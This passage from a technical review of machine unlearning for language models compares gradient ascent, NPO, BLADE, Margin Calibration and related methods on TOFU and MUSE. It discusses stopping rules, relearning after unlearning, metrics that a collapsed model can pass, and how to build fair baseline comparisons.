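Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They combined model utility, the probability of the forgotten answers, and the overlap between the model's output and those answers into one score. BLADE scored at least 0.80 on all three tasks, while PDU, the strongest competing method, scored 0.69 to 0.80. On a 3-billion-parameter model, PDU scored slightly higher than BLADE on the two larger tasks.

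The retrained model scored only 0.655 on the 1 per cent task, so BLADE's higher score means that it suppressed the answers more than retraining would. BLADE's stability doesn't come from the clamped entropy loss alone, because BLADE also trains several steps on retained data before each forgetting step and strengthens its retain term whenever the retain loss exceeds a limit.

There is less evidence that the unlikelihood loss works for unlearning. Mu and colleagues gave it a small weight while training maths models on correct solutions. Adding it lowered average single-attempt accuracy across six benchmarks from 26.2 to 25.6 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 38.8 to 37.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The models remained usable, but this was a mild test.

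### Changing the labels or limiting the weights

Label smoothing, a standard training technique, replaces the single correct token with a distribution that, in one version, gives that token a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. Combining it with gradient ascent doesn't remove the instability. If the model gives the target token probability p, ascent pushes the token's logit down with strength 1 − ε − p, which is still close to 1 − ε when p is near zero. When p exceeds 1 − ε, the push reverses and makes the token more probable. With ε = 0.1, this would happen to a token with a probability of 0.99.

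Smoothing works better with ordinary descent. If the operator trains the model towards a distribution that gives the target token a small probability t, the downward push on the token's logit is p − t, where p is the model's current probability for it. The push is zero when p = t and reverses when p falls below t. Choosing t is difficult, as it should be the retrained model's probability for that token in that context.

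Bounded adapters, such as the sine-based ones in *Stable Forgetting*, keep the ascent term but limit the weights. The push on the target doesn't weaken, so ascent can still drive the adapters towards their limits. Whether the model stays usable depends on how tight those limits are.

A different approach avoids ascent altogether. The operator first trains the model further on the forget set, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

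```
θ_new = θ − λ · (θ_memorised − θ)
```

The first stage uses ordinary descent, which slows down as p approaches 1, so the displacement stays moderate. The operator can then try several values of λ without training again. However, text the model has already memorised produces only a small displacement. If the weights were the two logits of the earlier example, training for another 51 units from p = 0.99 would widen the gap between them by only 0.71. Lowering p to 0.01 would then require λ = 13, and in a deep network such a long extrapolation could also change much of the model's other behaviour. Cha and colleagues describe related methods, known as task arithmetic, as needing little computation but having limited effectiveness in unlearning.

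### Stopping short of the retrained model

Yin and colleagues argue that current methods, including those with fading losses, stop too early. In 41 of their 42 combinations of method and model size, the forgotten answer remained more competitive with its strongest alternative than in the retrained model. They call this gap the margin cliff. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model that gradient difference had ruined. They also report that how competitive the forgotten answer remains predicts how much forgotten text returns after an attacker fine-tunes the model on 20 of the forgotten examples.

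They explain the gap by the balance between forgetting and retaining. When training with a retain term reaches a minimum, the two gradients cancel. A fading forget push weakens as p falls, while the retain term keeps supporting words and phrases that the two sets share. Yin and colleagues conclude that the balance holds the target's log-odds above some floor. The rest follows from a short inequality, since the strongest competitor's probability p* can't exceed 1 − p:

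```
margin = log p − log p*  ≥  log p − log(1 − p) = log-odds of the target
```

If the average log-odds are higher than the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be higher too. Yin and colleagues measured log-odds this high in 34 of the 42 cases. In seven others the inequality was too loose to prove this, but the unlearned model's margin was higher than the retrained model's.

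These measurements confirm that the methods stop short but don't explain why. The theorem assumes the floor, and all it uses about the forget loss is that training has reached a minimum. The retained text also shapes the retrained model, so its support for shared phrases doesn't obviously make the unlearned model forget less than the retrained one. In the single-context calculation, the unlikelihood loss settles at L · q(y)/(1 + L), below the q(y) that training on retained text alone would give. Slow progress is another possible reason, because fading losses take very long to lower an already small probability. Yin and colleagues reply that more training can't move the minimum, but that rules out slow progress only if the runs had reached the minimum.

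Fading gradients also can't explain the results for every method tested. Yin and colleagues say the gradient fades for the NPO family and JensUn, but doesn't vanish for gradient difference, PDU, UNDIAL and RMU (which disrupts the model's internal vectors). They assume the floor for these last four methods without deriving it. All four still stopped short of the retrained model at every size, apart from the ruined 8-billion-parameter model. Experimenters usually choose settings that preserve utility, which would favour early stopping whatever the loss.

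The link between fading losses and relearning is also uncertain. After 400 unlearning steps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their models either on unrelated facts or on the retain set, and counted the forgotten facts that came back:

| Method | Does the push on the target fade? | Recoverable facts after unlearning (per cent) | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | no | 1 | 48 | 53 |
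| Refusal by Kullback–Leibler divergence | yes | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | no | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn resisted relearning best even though its push fades, and it outperformed gradient difference, which did worst despite a push that doesn't fade. JensUn resisted relearning from the retain set only after the longer unlearning run. When unlearning lasted only 200 steps, 23 per cent of the facts returned. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the JensUn model on two of the five forgotten topics. It then recovered 5 per cent of the facts about the other three after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. Yin and colleagues, however, found that forgotten TOFU text returned substantially under every method they tested, including JensUn.

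Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether their models gave the right fact, while Yin and colleagues' main figure is word overlap with the forgotten answers. After Yin and colleagues' attack, the fourteen methods averaged an overlap of 0.41. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found the same overlap for a retrained 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU's 1 per cent task without any attack. The forget sets differ, but the match suggests that much of the overlap after relearning could come from stock phrases rather than recovered facts.

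### A hinge placed at the retrained model's margin

Yin and colleagues' remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a forgetting loss that depends on the margin m instead of on p. With m_ref for the retrained model's margin at the same position and κ for a constant that sets the sharpness of the bend:

```
loss = (1/κ) · log(1 + exp(κ · (m − m_ref)))

push on the target logit = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (m − m_ref)))
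```

When the model's margin is far above the retrained model's, the push is close to 1 however small p has become, as under ascent. It is one half when the two margins are equal and fades below that point, although Yin and colleagues call the loss non-saturating. The important difference is that the retrained model determines where the fading begins, separately for each token. The hinge is also one-sided, so it doesn't pull the margin back up once it has fallen below the retrained model's.

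Yin and colleagues apply it as a short final stage after another unlearning method, training adapters while still applying that method's loss. A Kullback–Leibler term on unrelated instructions limits other changes to the model. With the same settings throughout, the added stage lowered the average overlap after the relearning attack from 0.41 to 0.18. It also moved the margin below the retrained model's in 66 of 70 tests. The four exceptions had all started from UNDIAL, whose loss raises the target's probability again. Yin and colleagues name reduced utility on retained data as the main drawback.

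The remedy also overshoots. On the 10 per cent task with the smallest Llama model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, so the ratio of the strongest competitor's probability to the target's was about 2 × 10¹³ times what retraining would give. Yin and colleagues also ran tests that try to tell whether a text was in the training data. The raw scores fell for 13 of 14 methods, but they ended closer to chance for only six, because the others had gone past it.

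The main version of Margin Calibration needs the retrained model, which an operator normally doesn't have. A second version uses the original model's margins instead and adds a similar hinge to protect retained answers. Yin and colleagues report comparable gains from it, even though its forget hinge is largely inactive because the unlearned model's margins are already below the original model's. Those gains can't come mainly from a forgetting push that persists at low probabilities, so part of the main version's benefit may also come from something else, such as the extra training with the original method's loss.

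## What a gradient ascent baseline can show

Researchers now use gradient ascent mainly as a baseline, a simple method that a new one should beat. The significance of beating it depends on when the experimenter stopped the ascent run and what they measured. The experiments that introduced ascent to language models used a clear stopping rule, and ascent did much better in them than in most later comparisons.

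### The best case for ascent

Jang and colleagues worked with GPT-Neo, a family of language models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They chose the passages to forget from a public list of 15,000, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from such models. They made each model forget 1, 4, 8, 32 or 128 passages at once, with five random selections for each number. Every update used all the selected passages, so one pass over them was one update.

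Two measures decided when a run ended:

```
memorisation accuracy = share of positions where the model's most probable
                        token is the target token

extraction likelihood = share of 10-token sequences in the model's continuation
                        that also occur in the rest of the passage,
                        averaged over prompts of every length
```

For the second measure, the model receives the opening of the passage as its prompt and continues it by always choosing the most probable token. Before unlearning, Jang and colleagues computed both measures on 10,000 passages that the models had not seen in training. They used the results to set thresholds of 5 to 6 per cent for extraction likelihood and 30 to 34 per cent for memorisation accuracy, depending on the model. A run ended when the selected passages had reached both thresholds on average.

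The table gives the results for 32 passages. General accuracy is the average over nine tests of language, common sense and science. The dialogue score measures word overlap with reference replies.

| Parameters | Updates | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | General accuracy (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.2 | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
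| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model stopped reciting the passages after about eleven updates and lost almost nothing on either measure of ability. The middle-sized model kept its accuracy but lost a quarter of its dialogue score, and the smallest could barely hold a conversation. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at unlearning. Their results fit that conclusion, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence, and the larger models also needed fewer updates.

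Forgetting 128 passages at once did much more damage. In the five runs on the largest model, general accuracy fell from 52.3 per cent before unlearning to 50.2, 49.8, 48.4, 38.7 and 34.8 per cent. These runs differed only in which passages they used, so a researcher who did only one could have found either mild damage or a collapse.

When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group at a time, general accuracy hardly fell. The groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two updates each. Jang and colleagues suggest that the passages resemble one another, so forgetting one group partly unlearns the next. The stopping rule must also have helped, because it ended each later run almost immediately. In their experiment with ten books, Dou and colleagues made a full pass over the book for every request, whether or not the model still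 remembered it, and the damage to Llama built up.

These conditions suited gradient ascent. Thirty-two passages contain 6,400 tokens, a tiny part of GPT-Neo's training data, whereas in TOFU's largest task the model must forget a tenth of its fine-tuning data and retain very similar text about other authors. Jang and colleagues also tested whether the model could still recite the passages, not whether it matched a retrained model. Their results are good evidence that a short run can suppress a small amount of memorised text in a model with billions of parameters.

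### When to read the score

The same experiments show how much a few updates matter. Jang and colleagues also recorded results at an earlier point, when the 32 passages had become harder to extract than from an OPT model of the same size, which was trained on text with fewer duplicates. The table compares the two stopping points, with perplexity measured on unseen text from the Pile.

| Parameters | Updates: early stop | Updates: threshold | Perplexity: before | Early stop | Threshold | Dialogue: before | Early stop | Threshold |
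|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 11.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 577.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 8.0 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 11.1 |

About six more updates raised the smallest model's perplexity from 34 to 578. The largest model's dialogue score was above its starting value after five updates and below it after eleven, so someone could use the same run to argue that ascent improves a model or that it harms one.

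There are three common ways to choose the checkpoint:

| Choice | Needs the retrained model? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forget quality | yes | An operator couldn't find this checkpoint |
| Last checkpoint after a preset number of steps | no | The result depends on the number chosen |
| First checkpoint to reach a threshold fixed in advance | no, if the threshold comes from unseen text | The threshold may differ from what retraining would give |

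Zhang and colleagues used the first option for their main TOFU comparison, as did Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*.

Taking the best of many scores also inflates the result. The highest of ten independent scores from the same normal distribution is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 25 is about 2 above. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the effect within one run is smaller, but it grows when the experimenter also picks among learning rates.

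Jang and colleagues' most surprising claim, that ascent can make a model stronger, relies on this kind of choice. They report that the smallest model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent. They call this an extreme case. It is the best of 25 runs, 11 of which ended below 7 per cent. Two of the other four runs in the same group ended at 17.1 and 2.6 per cent. The gain is more credible for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose average over the five runs with 32 passages rose from 57.4 to 62.1 per cent.

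Choosing the best checkpoint favours an unstable method, since a steady one has no brief peak to select. Zhang and colleagues scored ascent at its best recorded checkpoint, which makes its failure on TOFU's two larger tasks more convincing. But they used the learning rate from the original TOFU experiments for every method. A lower rate would have spread the useful part of ascent's run over more steps, making the peak less likely to fall between scores, which they took only once per pass.

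Evaluating the last checkpoint avoids this selection but makes the result depend on an arbitrary number of updates. Jang and colleagues ran ten updates on the 1.3-billion-parameter model for each of eight kinds of text, unlearning eight passages at a time. Extraction likelihood ended between 0 and 0.6 per cent for seven kinds, but at 12.1 per cent for court opinions, twice the threshold. General accuracy fell by 0.4 points when the model unlearned emails and by 4.5 when it unlearned patents. Ten updates were therefore too few for court opinions and probably too many for patents.

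An operator can use a threshold fixed in advance, which adapts the length of the run to the text. However, Jang and colleagues' thresholds set only an upper limit on how much the model may memorise. One run on a single passage passed with a memorisation accuracy of 3.0 per cent, far below the 34 per cent for unseen text. The run had overshot, but it had not ruined the model, whose general accuracy was still 51.8 per cent.

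The thresholds also apply to the average over a group, so a group can pass while the model still recites one of its passages. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that different examples seem to unlearn at different rates. An operator could drop each passage from the forget set once it reached its threshold. Training would then stop directly lowering that passage's probability, much as it does with a loss that has a built-in limit, though updates for the remaining passages could still lower it.

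Unseen text is also an imperfect substitute for a retrained model. For example, Jang and colleagues show a passage from a standard software licence that appears in many code files. A model retrained without that one copy would still reproduce the licence, so lowering the licence's memorisation accuracy to the average for unseen text requires more forgetting than retraining would produce.

### Metrics that a ruined model passes

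Many measures of forgetting reward a model for failing to produce the forgotten text, so a model that can't write sentences scores perfectly. MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books, shows the problem. The table gives some of Zhou and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B on the news task.

| Model | Overlap with forgotten articles | Overlap on questions about them | Membership score | Overlap on retained questions |
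|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| Retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0 | 55.3 |
| Plain ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 18.6 | 0 |
| TPO | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 5.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO with retain term | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| TPO with retain term | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |

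TPO is Zhou and colleagues' method. It lowers the logits of only the words that carry unwanted information and trains the model to keep the rest of the passage. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original one. The membership score comes from a test that estimates whether a text was in the training data. The score is zero for the retrained model. A large positive score suggests that a model has forgotten too much, and a large negative score suggests that it has forgotten too little.

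Zhou and colleagues count lower overlap as better in the first two columns, so ascent gets a perfect score and beats the retrained model. The retrained model still overlaps with the articles by about 20 per cent because news stories share phrases and facts. If they instead measured distance from the retrained model's score, ascent's zero would be an error about half as large as the original model's.

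The membership score doesn't reliably detect the collapse. Plain TPO left the model scoring zero on the retained questions, yet its membership score of 2.6 was the closest to zero in the table. A membership test compares the model's predictions on training text with its predictions on other text, and a model that predicts all text badly may show hardly any difference. On the Harry Potter task, the ascent model also scored zero on both overlap measures and on the retained questions. Its membership score was −23.2, which by the benchmark's convention suggests too little forgetting.

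Membership tests can reveal overshoot in a model that still works. NPO with a retain term kept most of its score on retained questions, but its membership score was 109.6. The test could again tell the forgotten articles apart, this time because the model predicted them unusually badly. Yin and colleagues therefore report each test's distance from chance, in either direction, as well as its raw score.

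Averages can hide the problem too. Among the fourteen methods that Yin and colleagues compared on the smallest Llama model, PDU had the best combined forgetting score, 0.024 on a scale where lower is better. Its average over five membership tests was 0.472, closer to the chance level of 0.5 than any other method's. PDU would therefore have ranked first in a table that left out model utility, which was 0.000.

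Even TOFU's forget quality, which penalises overshooting, compares only the relative probabilities of right and wrong answers. A badly damaged model that no longer favours either can match the retrained model on this measure. When Yin and colleagues applied their own final stage to the fourteen unlearned models, only two of the resulting models passed the forget quality test, with p-values of 0.79 and 0.27, but these two had utilities of 0.04 and 0.07.

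A stricter test of forgetting doesn't solve this problem. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 questions and found poor agreement, since a model can state a fact in different words, or repeat most of a sentence and get the fact wrong. When they used a language model as judge and asked up to fifteen paraphrases of each question, the measured share of facts remembered after unlearning rose by up to 43 per cent. Their test therefore detects methods that forget too little, but a model that answers every paraphrase with nonsense still passes. This is how plain ascent left no recoverable facts in their experiment.

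Detecting a ruined model therefore requires measuring what it can still do, and multiple-choice tests are weak for this because a model can score points by guessing. On Jang and colleagues' nine tests, a model that guessed on the eight multiple-choice ones and got nothing right on LAMBADA would average about 31 per cent. The smallest GPT-Neo started at 43.4 per cent, so its average would fall by only about 12 points even if it collapsed completely. In the worst of the runs with 128 passages on the largest model, the LAMBADA score fell from 62.2 to 0.4 per cent, but the score on PubMedQA, a biomedical test, went from 57.0 to 57.9 per cent. The model may have been giving the same answer to nearly every PubMedQA question.

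Jang and colleagues left perplexity out of their main comparison, arguing that ascent flattens the predictions without changing which token ranks first. This fits the early part of an ascent run, when entropy rises. But perplexity did reveal damage to the smallest model, rising more than thirtyfold while general accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The dialogue score and some of the sampled text also showed damage. After unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model continued one passage by repeating the phrase "working on a CG art project for a while now". This repetition has almost no overlap with the original text, so it helps the model meet the threshold.

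### How recent papers use the baseline

Papers from 2025 and 2026 treat gradient ascent differently. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues made it the subject of their study and reported every setting they tried. Singh and colleagues included it in their tables and commented that it unlearns effectively but leaves the model unusable for open-ended tasks. In one experiment, they used a much lower learning rate for it than for gradient difference, which suggests that they tuned it separately. Yin and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it diverges.

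A comparison of usable methods can reasonably leave out gradient ascent. A row of zeros is less informative than it looks, because any method that leaves the model working will beat it. The zeros also don't show that ascent's steady push caused the collapse. In Zhou and colleagues' news results, NPO and TPO also scored zero on retained questions when trained without retained data, although NPO's push fades. They attribute this to the large forget set. When the settings ruin every method, the comparison can't separate the effect of a steady push from that of a fading one.

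Adding a retain term raised TPO's score on retained questions from 0 to 43.7. Comparing this version of TPO with plain ascent would therefore credit the new loss with a gain that came mostly from the retained data. Gradient difference is the right baseline here, as it was for Cha and colleagues' hinge loss, and Zhou and colleagues include it. They also used ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words in TOFU answers, and rightly gave the same markings to ascent, NPO and other baselines. In most cases, the markings helped those methods keep more utility at a similar forget quality, so not all of TPO's advantage over the ordinary versions of these methods comes from its loss.

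Shared software removes some of the differences between papers. OpenUnlearning, a 2025 framework of unlearning methods and metrics, supplied the TOFU starting models and retrained models for Yin and colleagues' comparison. They scored the fourteen existing methods with its official evaluator and their own method with a different one. The two evaluators gave very similar forgetting scores, but on the same fourteen models the official one gave an average utility of 0.44 and the other gave 0.27. Their main table therefore shows their method lowering utility from 0.44 to 0.11, when the drop is from 0.27 to 0.11 if one evaluator is used throughout. Yin and colleagues explain the discrepancy, but a reader who took the baseline from one paper and the new method from another could not notice it.

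Settings cause similar disagreements. PDU left the model with no utility in Yin and colleagues' comparison, but it was the strongest competitor to BLADE in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests on a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. Neither result shows what PDU does at its best, and no single row in a results table shows that for gradient ascent either.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of gradient ascent starts with a sweep of learning rates. When Jang and colleagues varied the rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model forgot quickly at high rates but lost general ability. At low rates it kept that ability but didn't reach the forgetting threshold within ten passes. The low-rate runs might have reached it later, so the experimenter also needs to vary the number of steps and save checkpoints often enough to evaluate the model's states between unchanged and ruined.

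Plotting every checkpoint's retained ability against its forgetting gives a trade-off curve for each method. If one curve is better than another at every level of retained ability, the choice of checkpoint can't reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much lost ability the operator will accept.

Such curves also help show whether NPO and similar losses do anything that well-timed ascent can't. On a single token, these losses differ from ascent only in speed, so stopping ascent at the right moment would give the same result. Any real advantage must come from how a loss weights tokens and examples relative to each other. A table of final scores mixes this advantage with the effect of speed, whereas a trade-off curve leaves out time. Zhang and colleagues drew such curves for their small synthetic classifier, choosing the learning rate for each method by a search.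 NPO without retained data still did better than plain ascent, so its benefit there was more than a slower collapse.

When a paper reports only one point per method, readers can still compare methods that retained about the same ability. In the news table, NPO, SimNPO and TPO with retain terms all scored between 42 and 46 on retained questions. Measured by overlap with the articles, NPO removed more than retraining did, and the other two removed less. On questions about the articles, all three scored higher than the retrained model, and NPO came closest to it. TPO came closest on the membership test, so no method was best on every measure. Gradient difference scored only 5.9 on retained questions, too low to compare with the other three. An earlier checkpoint from its run might have scored 43, and its forgetting scores at that checkpoint could be compared with theirs.

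Each curve also needs several runs. With the same settings but different passages to forget, Jang and colleagues' largest model lost from 2 to 17 points of general accuracy, and an average would hide that some runs collapsed. Reporting each run, as they do in an appendix, is more useful. Averaging over the forget set can also hide failures on some examples. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the distance from the retrained networks, so a method can't score well if it fails to match them on a tenth of the images.

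Sweeping learning rates and random seeds takes modest compute on a benchmark like TOFU. Ten passes over the largest forget set take about 125 updates, so five learning rates with five seeds each take roughly 3,100. Fine-tuning the original model for five passes over all 4,000 pairs takes 625 updates, so the whole sweep uses about as much compute as five such runs. Scoring every checkpoint would probably take more compute than the updates.

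A trade-off curve shows what a method can reach, but an operator also needs a rule for stopping. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that experimenters should fix the criterion for choosing settings before they deploy the method, or at least choose the settings without looking at the final measure. On TOFU, experimenters could tune the learning rate and stopping threshold on one group of authors, using a retrained model, and then apply both unchanged to other groups. Yin and colleagues come close to this with their own method. They chose its settings on five models from the smallest Llama's 10 per cent task and kept those settings for every other model size and benchmark, but the five models also count in their headline result.

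None of the experiments above tested ascent this way. If one threshold worked across many groups of authors, operators could use ascent without a retrained model. If each group needed a different threshold, a good score at the best checkpoint would have no practical use.
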